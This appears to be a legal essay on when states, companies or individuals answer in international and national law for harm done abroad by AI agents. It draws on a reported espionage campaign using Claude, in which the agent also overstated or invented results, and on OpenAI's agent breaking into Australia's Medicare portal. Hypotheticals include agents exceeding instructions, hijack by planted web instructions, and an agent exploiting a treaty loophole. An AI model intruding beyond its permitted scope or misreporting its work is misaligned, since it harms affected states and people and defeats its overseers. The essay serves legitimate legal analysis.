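# Who answers in law when a delegated AI agent does harm abroad

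## State responsibility, AI agents and four cases to test the rules on

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken its obligations and what it then owes. Diplomats and judges developed these rules by looking at the conduct of soldiers, police officers, officials and the private groups that governments hire or arm. Governments now have to apply the same rules to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes its own steps towards a goal someone has given it, for example by running code or using websites. It can do harm in a country where neither its developer (the body that built the model) nor its deployer (the body that set the agent to work) has an office, server or employee. Nobody can sue the agent or imprison it. Only a state, a company or a human being can answer for the harm, and the rules differ for each.

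### Attribution and breach

The standard text is the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility for short. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the General Assembly, drafted it. The Commission had begun the project forty years earlier, according to *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but international courts apply most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow its rules in practice and accept them as binding.

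The central concept is the internationally wrongful act, which Article 2 defines as an action or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the state's own. The law needs a rule for whose conduct counts because a state can act only through people and, now, through their machines. The conduct is a breach if it conflicts with what the state has promised by treaty or owes under custom. Either element can be present without the other. A navy that seizes a pirate ship acts for its state but breaches no obligation. If a gang robs a foreign bank, the robbery causes harm but is not attributable to any state. Because omissions count, a state can also be responsible for failing to take reasonable steps against harm that private parties do from its territory. Lawyers call the duty to take these steps due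 diligence.

The definition contains no general requirement of fault or damage. In its commentary on Article 1, reprinted in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the Commission explained that one must look first at what the particular obligation requires, and only then at the Articles' general conditions. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, and the rules on cross-border pollution generally require significant harm. Where the obligation has no such condition, a state that breaks it by mistake and harms nobody has still committed a wrongful act. It therefore helps a government little to plead that nobody wanted its AI agent to do what it did. Nor can the government rely on its own law, since under Article 3 an act can be lawful at home and wrongful internationally. Where an obligation does require intent, a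 court would have to look for it in the people who set the agent its task.

### States, companies and individuals

State responsibility applies mainly between states. The injured state makes the claim through diplomacy, or before a tribunal such as the International Court of Justice if both sides have accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction. It can obtain an end to the conduct and reparation, which may mean money, restoration of what was there before, or an apology. The process does not send anyone to prison or find any official guilty.

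National law governs a company's civil liability. Victims sue in a national court and usually have to prove that they suffered a loss and that the company was careless or broke a contract or a statute. If they win, the company pays them.

The remaining route is criminal liability, which mainly concerns individuals, although many countries, including Australia, can also prosecute companies. A prosecutor has to prove the act and, for most serious offences, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The standard of proof for both is much higher than in a civil claim.

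One event can set off several of these at once. In July 1985 French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer, Fernando Pereira. A New Zealand court convicted two of the agents of manslaughter. France apologised to New Zealand and paid it seven million US dollars, and Greenpeace won separate damages from France in an arbitration. The convictions did not discharge France's debt to New Zealand, nor did the payment to New Zealand settle what France owed Greenpeace. When one of these routes fails, the others may still be open.

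Security researchers, foreign ministries and lawyers use the word "attribution" differently. Researchers mean technical tracing, which is working out from accounts, servers and habits of work which group carried out an intrusion. Foreign ministries often mean public blame, a statement that names another government and may rest on secret intelligence and no stated legal theory. Lawyers mean deciding whether conduct counts as the act of a state, which tracing alone doesn't settle. Even if investigators know for certain which six people were at the keyboards, lawyers must still establish whether those people were state officials, private persons acting on a state's instructions, or patriots acting by themselves. The intrusion is the state's act in only some of these situations. Similarly, when a company admits what its agent did, everyone knows whose agent it was, but the admission doesn't by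 itself make any government responsible.

### Why the agent cannot answer, and why the company often does not

An AI agent has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. States have legal personality, and companies have it through a legal fiction. Because an agent cannot own money, a court could not order it to pay damages. Shutting it down might prevent further harm but would not compensate the people already harmed.

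The law does not recognise any intent in an agent either. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, who called agents "a poor fit" for computer-crime offences because, without legal personality, an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". The prosecutor must instead prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company behind it. Hattie expects that to be very difficult where the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. This is a much bigger problem for criminal law than for state responsibility, because a state that claims a breach of a rule with no mental element does not have to prove intent or knowledge.

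International law mostly does not bind companies directly. States make treaties with one another, custom grows out of what states do, and the resulting duties fall on states. The exceptions are limited. Investment treaties give companies rights against governments, and a company director who takes part in a war crime can be guilty of it as an individual. But the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, and the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out a responsibility for companies that is not legally binding. If a company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry's server, the company may have committed an offence under that country's law and may owe damages. It has not violated the country's sovereignty in the legal sense, because respect for sovereignty is a duty that states owe each other. A claimant who wants a state to answer must either attribute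 the company's conduct to that state or show that the state failed to perform a duty of its own.

### Obligations a harmful agent might breach

If the agent's conduct is attributable to the state, whether the state has committed a wrongful act depends on the obligation at issue. Five obligations are likely to come up.

The most serious obligation is the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Most states that have published a view accept that a cyber operation can amount to force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack. If an agent opened the gates of a dam above a town, that would probably count as force, but copying files would not.

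The rule of non-intervention bars a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its elections or economic policy. In its 1986 judgment on US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of the prohibition. That makes the rule hard to apply to an agent that goes wrong. An agent that accidentally enters an electoral commission's database while gathering statistics may do real damage, but it is not obvious that this amounts to coercion.

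Human rights law protects life and privacy, among other things. States owe these duties to people within their jurisdiction, but they disagree about whether that includes a person abroad whose only contact with the state is that its software copied their medical file. The law of war applies only in armed conflict or occupation, where its rules are detailed and strict. If an agent used by a state selected targets without distinguishing civilians from fighters, or disabled a hospital's systems, the state could immediately be in breach.

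Sovereignty is the rule most likely to matter for ordinary intrusions and also the least settled. States agree that they may not send police across a border without consent, but they disagree about whether an equivalent rule covers remote entry into computers. In 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, set out the United Kingdom's position that there is no such specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. France took the opposite view in 2019 and treats a state's penetration of French computer systems as a possible breach of sovereignty in itself. The African Union's common position of 2024 goes at least as far and requires no minimum of harm. Other states accept the rule but call an intrusion a violation only if it has some effect, such as lost function or physical damage. Spying complicates the question because international law has no general prohibition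 on it and most capable states do it.

This disagreement can decide a case. Suppose an agent plainly run by a ministry enters a foreign government's server without permission, reads some files and leaves. On the African Union's view, the ministry's state has committed a wrongful act. On the British view, it has done so only if some other rule of international law forbids the intrusion. Even when the agent's conduct is clearly attributable to the state, the state is responsible only if that conduct also breaches one of its international obligations.

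### The ministry, the contractor and the hackers

Agents can have quite different relationships with a state, and four cases cover most of the range. Two are invented (the ministry and the contractor) and two have happened (the hackers and the laboratory).

In the **ministry case**, a government runs its own agent, with no company in between, and the agent exceeds its instructions. For example, officials in a transport ministry tell an agent to collect shipping data about a neighbouring country from public sources only. The agent breaks into the computer systems of the neighbour's port authority and corrupts the schedule, so that ships wait for days. The case is difficult because the officials had forbidden what the agent did.

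In the **contractor case**, a company runs the agent for a government under contract. The agent might screen visa applicants for a border agency and, while doing so, take records from a foreign police database without permission. Whether the agent's acts count as the state's depends largely on the kind of work. Border control is a public power that the law may entrust to a private body, whereas translating the agency's brochures is a service any customer could buy. Both jobs would be done under a government contract, but the contract does not obviously make the agent's acts the state's in both.

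The **hackers case** involves a state, though indirectly, and a foreign company's commercial product. The facts come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. It judged the operators to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the following ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

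The campaign was new in how it divided the work between humans and AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to decide when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the humans for two to ten minutes. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

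The human operators left most of the steps to the agent, but they approved the break-ins, so the agent's autonomy does not cut the legal link between them and the harm. The link between the operators and the Chinese state is weaker. "State-sponsored" is a researcher's term with no fixed legal meaning. It can cover an intelligence officer, a freelancer on a monthly fee, or a group that the authorities merely tolerate, and Anthropic neither named a Chinese agency nor published the evidence for the connection. Anthropic's own position is also unusual, because it built the agent and ran the service, but the operators got the model to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

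### The laboratory: OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

In the **laboratory case**, a company's agent enters a foreign government's system while working on the company's own business. This happened in Australia in June 2026. The main facts are fairly well established, largely because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct the sequence of events.

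OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Then, between about four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, to look up aggregate figures about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said the breach occurred during training on an internal-only model that lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

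According to OpenAI's notice to the agency, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it read back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The test file is minor, but it means that the agent wrote to a government server as well as reading from it.

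Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion for almost two months. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked several platforms during capability tests, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company then began searching its past training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions, according to Information Age. It found the Medicare intrusion around 11 August, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. The agency found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at the UN General Assembly in New York on 23 September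 (24 September in Australia).

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to", and apologised for both the access and its response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he told members the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". By then, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025.

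Reports differ on how sensitive the portal was. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe it as containing private information, while Information Age calls it a largely non-sensitive platform. Both agree that the agent did not reach individual medical records, and Information Age's description better fits the portal's purpose. The reported number of systems has also changed. On the day of the disclosure, Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, described three other government systems as potentially compromised. By 10 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), OpenAI had given notice of a sixth Australian government site.

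People also disagree about what kind of event it was. OpenAI describes it as "actions we did not intend". Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, finds the label "misaligned" a little disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Her objection also has some force in law, because the more a developer trains an agent to get past barriers, the harder it becomes to call a particular break-in unforeseeable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. That claim needs qualifying, since Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that its agent had gained access to government agencies. Humans picked the targets in that campaign, whereas no one has shown that a human picked Services Australia in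 June 2026.

The laboratory case is difficult for state responsibility because OpenAI set the task for its own purposes, while training and testing its own model. The company is American, but nationality alone does not make a company's conduct the conduct of its state, so a claim against the United States would need some further link. The harm was small, but that matters less, because if a US government department had run the same agent, Australia would have needed to show only a breach, not a loss. Showing a breach would then have raised the dispute over sovereignty.

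Australia's response has focused mostly on new rules. In September Albanese set up a taskforce to examine the incident and consider law-enforcement and legislative options, and promised that there would "obviously be legal consequences". OpenAI has promised a separate local response task force. Government agencies also carried out a rapid review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested it did so for national security reasons.

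The recommendations include considering mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and exploring a new offence. The offence would apply to a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Liability would then depend on what the company did to prevent the harm rather than what it intended. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties, and intends to bring legislation to parliament in 2027.

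It is not publicly known whether OpenAI broke any existing Australian law. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, wants the company prosecuted. The Guardian has reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically committed an offence, he gave no direct reply. He also avoided a direct answer on whether the June intrusion would have breached the planned laws.

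## When a government runs the agent itself

Attribution should be easiest in the ministry case, because there is no company between the government and the agent, and a transport ministry is clearly part of the state. The government's main defence is that its officials told the agent to use only public sources, but the agent broke into the port authority's systems anyway. Claims commissions decided about a century ago that this defence fails when a human official acts against instructions, but lawyers still disagree about whether it fails when software does.

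### Officials who exceed their orders

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. The commentary in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* gives "organ" a very wide meaning that covers ministries, courts, parliaments, provincial governments, mayors and police officers. A body can be an organ even if its work is commercial. It can also have its own accounts and legal personality under national law, because a state cannot avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate entities. After the Second World War, a Franco-Italian commission held Italy to its peace treaty over a decree issued by the autonomous region of Sicily. A town council's use of an AI agent is therefore an act of the state, just as a foreign ministry's would be.

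Under Article 7, as adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), an organ's conduct counts as the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that the organ was acting in its official capacity. Without this rule, a government could escape nearly any claim by producing an internal order that someone had ignored, and a foreign victim cannot check such orders.

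Two Mexican cases show how far the rule goes. In 1880 a mob in the town of Angangueo besieged three Americans in a house. Soldiers sent to disperse the mob opened fire on the house instead. A US–Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1926, although the soldiers had done the opposite of what they were sent to do. In the second case, two Mexican officers demanded money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, took him to a barracks when he refused, and shot him. A French–Mexican commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their rank and the means that came with it. The commission would have excused Mexico only if the killing had been unconnected to their official functions.

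That exception for private acts would seldom apply to an AI agent, because an agent doesn't act in a private capacity. An agent that breaks into a port authority's systems while gathering shipping data for the ministry is acting for the ministry throughout. The exception might matter if an outsider hijacked the agent, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent read and obeyed. The agent would then be doing the outsider's work with the state's equipment, and the state would be responsible, if at all, for failing to secure it.

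The law of war has a similar rule. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The Commission cited it as confirmation of Article 7, since it plainly covers acts committed against orders. Some lawyers think "all acts" also covers soldiers' private crimes. In 2005 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to Ugandan troops in the Congo and treated it as irrelevant whether they had exceeded their authority.

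Some writers consider Article 4 sufficient. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, treats AI-assisted hostilities by a state's armed forces as attributable to the state under that article, and finds attribution harder only where a non-state armed group uses the technology. But Article 7 refers to organs and Article 91 refers to persons. On the usual reading an AI agent is neither, so, like a lorry, it cannot exceed its authority in the sense of Article 7.

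### The argument that nobody acted

A government could try to turn this gap in the wording into a defence. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. International law attributes only human conduct to a state.
2. No human being chose what the agent did.
3. So the state did not do it.

Good authority supports the first premise. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 2, an act of a state requires that a person or group acted or failed to act. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, calls human conduct a precondition for state responsibility and points out that the "entities" in the Articles are bodies made up of people. She criticises scholars who find attribution straightforward because armed forces are state organs. In her view, they skip the question of whether there was any human conduct to attribute. Pacholska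 (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also accepts that only human conduct counts on a plain reading of current law.

However, the premise is true only in a modest form. The commentary requires *some* human action or omission, but it does not require a human to perform every step between a decision and its effect. States have always acted through things as well as people. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. The Indian government blamed a technical malfunction and expressed regret, but it did not deny that the missile's flight was an Indian act. An omission can also make a state responsible. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine damage to British warships, without needing to find that Albania had laid the mines, because Albania must have known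 they were in its waters and gave no warning.

The second premise rests on a confusion between choosing the harm and choosing to use the agent. Nobody at the ministry chose the break-in, but officials chose to use an agent, wrote its instructions, connected it to the internet and decided how long it could run before anyone looked at the results. All of that is human conduct by state organs. A state's responsibility also doesn't generally depend on whether anyone chose the harm. In March 2007, about 170 Swiss soldiers on a night exercise lost their way and marched into Liechtenstein. The incursion was attributable to Switzerland even though none of them meant to enter a foreign country.

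A defender of the argument can reply that the officials' conduct was too remote from the harm. Whether this reply works depends on whether attribution requires causation, and specialists disagree about that. Boutin holds that attribution relies on a causal link between something a human did and the breach. She would not base attribution on an operator who had an abort button but no realistic chance to use it. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), calls this view a fundamental error, arguing that state responsibility is not based on factual causation. Pacholska likewise thinks nobody needs to prove a causal link between the physical action and the harm.

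The commentary partly supports Gupta and Pacholska. It bases attribution on criteria set by international law, "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". A tribunal can therefore attribute an official's conduct to the state without asking what the conduct led to. But many obligations forbid a result, such as damage to another state's systems, and to find a breach of one of these, the tribunal must find that the state's conduct caused the result. A claimant should have little trouble showing this in the ministry case, since the intrusion would not have happened without the task and the network connection.

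### Attributing the decision to deploy

Boutin herself looks for the relevant human conduct earlier in the process. She argues that as machines take over more of the work, the decisions that count move away from the person at the console, towards the commanders, officials and developers who chose the system and set its limits. She develops this argument for four kinds of system.

With some systems, the operator is in control. If a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the scene directly, the law attributes the soldier's own conduct to the state. Other systems run by themselves once switched on. An air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, identifies and fires at incoming threats. An operator may be able to abort, but has very little time and a poor view of the situation. Boutin would base attribution on the decision to deploy the battery and on the limits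 set for it.

Decision-support systems, which suggest targets for a human to approve, are an intermediate case. The human formally decides, but the system processes more data, faster, than anyone can check, and people tend to accept its recommendations. Boutin would therefore look at how much control the operator actually had. Where that control was superficial, the better basis for responsibility is the decision to adopt the system, since those who made it were in a position to find out what the system could and could not do.

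The ministry's agent does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Like the air-defence battery, it acts without anyone approving each step. But a battery does one thing within narrow limits, while an agent with a computer and an internet connection can try many things that nobody listed in advance. Attribution through the officials should still work, because they decided to let the agent run unsupervised. Officials will also find it harder to say they had no warning, because after the intrusions of 2026, anyone who leaves a capable agent unattended on the open internet has reason to know that it may break into something.

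Boutin's remaining category is a speculative future system so independent that its link to any human conduct could be "too vague and weak" to support attribution. She suggests that such a system could itself count as an agent of the state, acting under the state's instructions or control, so that its conduct would be directly attributable to the state. She also thinks Article 7 could then become relevant. She dislikes this solution because it treats software as an independent subject, and she would rather keep humans in that role. She concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, the term scholars use for harm that nobody has to answer for. Gupta is therefore not quite right to read her as absolving the state when a system is this independent.

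She also argues that a state can be responsible before its system has harmed anyone. When a ministry or an army builds or buys a system, that is already an act of the state, and some obligations apply at that stage. Article 36 of the same 1977 protocol, for example, requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin uses this rule and human rights duties to develop a general approach she calls compliance by design. Under this approach, a state must test what it develops or acquires, ask its suppliers for information, and stop or redesign a project that cannot be made to comply. She writes that wilful blindness "is not an excuse". The duties she relies on are less specific outside the military. No treaty obliges a transport ministry to carry out a legal review before it sends an agent to look for shipping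 data.

Gupta points out an awkward consequence of basing attribution on deployment. If the agent is only a tool, Article 7 applies to the officials who used it, and in the ministry case they followed the rules and stayed within their authority, even though the agent broke the rules. The state can be responsible only for what the officials did and the results. That is enough for a breach if the obligation forbids the result, but if the obligation is to take care, a government with careful officials may have breached nothing, even though its agent caused serious harm.

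### Treating the agent as a state organ

Pacholska tests the law with a hypothetical case set at an army base near a front line. The base has a defence system that identifies approaching people as threats if they carry weapons, are within a set distance and ignore warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack by an armed group and walk towards the base. The system identifies them as a potential target. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they wrongly confirm it, and the commander orders the shooting. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires.

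Pacholska finds the state responsible for the autonomous shooting under existing law, because the commander, a state organ, acted wrongfully in deciding to use such a system. Boutin reaches the same result, but Pacholska is uneasy about making the state's responsibility depend on the commander's wrongful conduct. A weapon might pass its legal review and still malfunction in the conditions for which the army had tested it. It seems unfair to her that a commander who used it in those conditions should then face disciplinary or criminal charges.

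Pacholska's alternative is to attribute the weapon's conduct directly to the state, by treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state and applying the rules for organs to them. By "fully autonomous" she means machine-learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a framework set in advance. The commentary on the Articles often mentions "organs or agents" without defining an agent. The International Court of Justice defined the word in 1949, in an opinion on injuries to United Nations staff, as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that would prevent extending it to objects. She is clear that no court has done this and that she is proposing a change in the law. States would answer for their objects much as they do for their organs, without the weapon becoming a legal person or a moral agent.

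The unfairness that worries her is smaller than it looks, because a state can be responsible for what its commander did without the commander being guilty of anything. Discipline and criminal law have their own requirements. Her proposal adds more where Boutin's approach cannot establish responsibility, which is when a machine does harm even though its users took every reasonable care. If the machine's own conduct counts as the state's, the users' care is no longer enough to clear the state. Article 7 would also apply in full, so an agent that ignored its instructions would be treated like the soldiers at Angangueo.

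One could instead use the idea of an independent machine to argue that the state is not responsible. According to Gupta, the scholar Jaemin Lee thinks that state responsibility for AI will depend on a final conclusion about "the nature of AI". In Gupta's account, Lee worries that AI systems may escape human control so far that they warrant legal personality. It would then be problematic to hold the creator or owner responsible for actions that they neither knew of nor controlled.

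Gupta replies that the existing rules can handle current and future systems. The state is responsible, he argues, either through the humans who deployed the system or under its separate duty to prevent harm, which applies regardless of who acted. He also mentions Paola Gaeta, another international lawyer, who would attribute even a fully autonomous system's conduct to the state because a state official deployed it. Gupta concedes that a system might one day be so independent that its connection to any particular state is questionable.

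Lee's doubt has a further weakness. A state answers for its soldiers, even though a soldier is a legal person with a mind of their own and may do things that no superior knows of or can prevent. If AI agents came to resemble people, they would become more like the officials whom Article 7 already covers. To escape responsibility, a government must therefore claim that its agent is too independent to be a tool but not enough like a person to be an official. The claim isn't absurd, since no existing rule makes software an organ, but it is awkward for a government that put the agent into operation itself.

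### Reading the Articles to cover agents

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Two rival governments could then make promises about how their agents will behave. The scheme could work technically even if the agents' legal status stayed unclear, but the promises are worth more if a state has to answer when its agent breaks the treaty. The article takes a less certain view of present law than Boutin does, and warns that agents with neither legal personality nor a state to which their conduct can be attributed would leave a responsibility gap. It also warns that a sophisticated agent might itself work out that a treaty between states does not bind it, and exploit the loophole.

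The article compares four ways to close the gap. States could negotiate a special liability treaty for AI, but that would be slow. They could give agents international legal personality, but that would separate the agent from its state and so defeat the purpose. They could make agents legal persons under national law and designate them as state organs. Or they could interpret the existing Articles in an evolving way, so that an agent's conduct is attributable to the deploying state even though the agent is not a legal person. The article favors the last option, mainly because it requires the least new law.

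The textual argument for treating an agent as a state organ has two parts. Article 4 covers "any person or entity" that has the status of an organ, and the legal scholar Samuli Haataja, whom the paper quotes, finds it easy to regard autonomous software as an entity. The commentary requires only "some" human action, and people nearly always help configure, prompt and launch an agent. The paper also uses a test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, under which a group that depends completely on a state can count as its organ even if national law does not call it one. An agent needs a continuous supply of computing power to exist, so one that runs on a government's computing resources looks completely dependent on that government.

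Some of this is strained. The commentary's sentence requiring "some action or omission" by humans introduces the question of which *persons* act for the state, so its drafters were plainly thinking of humans. If the human part in launching an agent is enough, that part can itself be the act of the state, and the agent's conduct need not be attributed separately. The sentence therefore supports Boutin's approach at least as well as the evolving reading. The argument from dependence is better, because the court devised its test for armed groups that might have had purposes and resources of their own, and software running on a ministry's account is much less plausibly independent than the Nicaraguan rebels were.

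States could make most of this argument unnecessary by adding a clause to their next treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests one that makes each party responsible for any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. The Articles allow this because they apply only where states have not agreed on a more specific rule. Space law already has such a rule for objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. Canada relied on the convention after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over its northern territories in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

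### A hospital goes offline

Attribution settles only whose act it was. Suppose the transport ministry now tells its agent to map the computer network of the neighbouring country's port authority, listing the machines and how they connect. The officials order it to change nothing. The port shares some equipment with a nearby public hospital. One of the agent's probes takes down the hospital's patient-record system for two days, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.

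When a ministry runs an AI agent, its state has acted, at least through the officials who deployed the agent. Whether that state has broken international law depends on which obligation the injured state invokes.

| Obligation | Does a mental element matter? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | No, for states that accept the rule | A breach, since the system lost its function; on the British view there is no such rule to breach |
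| Non-intervention | Coercion is hard to show without an aim of influencing the other state | Probably no breach |
| Ban on the use of force | Disputed; scale and effects matter most | Unlikely for a two-day outage, arguable if patients died |
| Right to life | Carelessness can be enough | Depends on whether the patients were within the state's jurisdiction |
| Protection of hospitals in wartime | Partly; much turns on the care that commanders took | A breach is likely if nobody checked what the agent could reach |

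Where a mental element does matter, the commentary refers to the intention or knowledge of "relevant State organs or agents". An agent's log might show that it identified the machine as a hospital's and carried on. If only humans can act for the state, the state knew nothing until an official read the log. If the agent is akin to an organ, one could argue that the state knew at once, but a court would then have to decide what it means for software to know something. Pacholska lists the application of the organ rules to non-human agents among the matters that need more research. On either view, officials who receive such a log and let the agent continue are in a much worse position.

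The Articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, including consent, self-defence and necessity, but mistake of fact is not one of them. A mistake can therefore excuse a state only if the obligation itself allows for it. Pacholska concludes that an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake arguably does not violate the principle of distinction, the rule that forbids attacks on civilians. On her view, the state in her story whose commander relied on the sentries would have committed no breach, provided that the commander had taken every feasible precaution.

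She acknowledges that little authority supports that view. In 2005 the commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia rejected a claim over shelled civilian property because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In a 2017 case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the English High Court described the principle as a ban on intentional attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Other scholars regard the principle as objective and point out that intent appears only in the definition of the corresponding war crime. States often pay compensation without admitting liability, but this doesn't support either side because they do the same for obvious violations.

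Pacholska argues that the mistake rule, if it exists, applies equally to false information from a sentry and from an AI system. The rule depends on whether the commander checked the target as far as possible. That gives governments some reason to keep a human check in place, since they cannot plead mistake without one. If the ministry's agent belonged to an army at war and shut down the hospital during a mapping operation, nobody could plead that an officer had mistaken the hospital for a barracks, because no officer had considered the hospital. The question would be why the army had let the agent work on a network without finding out what else was connected to it. Pacholska leaves open how the law should treat malfunctions. Lawyers have traditionally not regarded harm from a technical error as a breach of the law of war, but she warns against treating every malfunction of an AI system as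 a technical error.

As a last resort, the government might plead force majeure. Under the International Law Commission's Article 23, an irresistible force or unforeseen event can excuse a state if it was beyond the state's control and made compliance "materially impossible". The state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct produced the situation or if it had assumed the risk. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical failure of a weapon usually qualifies, but she distinguishes it from a failure in design. An agent that disregards a limit in order to finish its task is closer to a design failure, since nothing in it has broken. The ministry could also have complied by refusing the agent access to the port's network or by assigning the mapping to a person.

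### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

States have so far discussed these questions mainly in relation to weapons. The chief forum is a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles but could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Its 2022 report states that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including acts that may involve such weapons, "entails international responsibility of that state". Lawyers now quote this sentence more often than any other on responsibility.

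The sentence only repeats Article 1 of the Articles and adds that weapons are no exception, so a government could accept it and still deny that its weapon's conduct was an act of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* treats it as a sign of emerging state practice in favour of attribution, which is a generous reading. A more informative sentence in the report requires the humans who plan and conduct attacks to comply with the law of war. Like Boutin, the experts evidently expected responsibility to arise from the conduct of people, not of the machine.

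Political statements outside the treaty take the same position. A 2024 summit on military AI ended with a "Blueprint for Action", which affirms that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". By October of that year, 57 states had endorsed a separate declaration on responsible military use of AI, which contains only non-binding commitments. These texts make it politically awkward for a government to blame its software, but none of them sets out how a tribunal should decide a case in which every human involved behaved properly.

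In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not settle its legal force. A binding instrument could include its own rule of attribution, which would take priority over the Articles among the states that joined. A political declaration could not displace the Articles, though it might influence how courts read them. Either instrument would be about weapons, so it would probably not cover a transport ministry's agent that crashes a hospital's records while mapping a port.

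## When a company exercises public powers through an agent

In the contractor case, a company runs the AI agent that screens a government's visa applicants. The company is not a state organ, so the rule that attributes a ministry's acts to the state does not cover it. The International Law Commission wrote Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility for bodies of this kind. Governments were delegating public work to corporations and semi-public bodies, and the article was meant to keep states responsible for that work.

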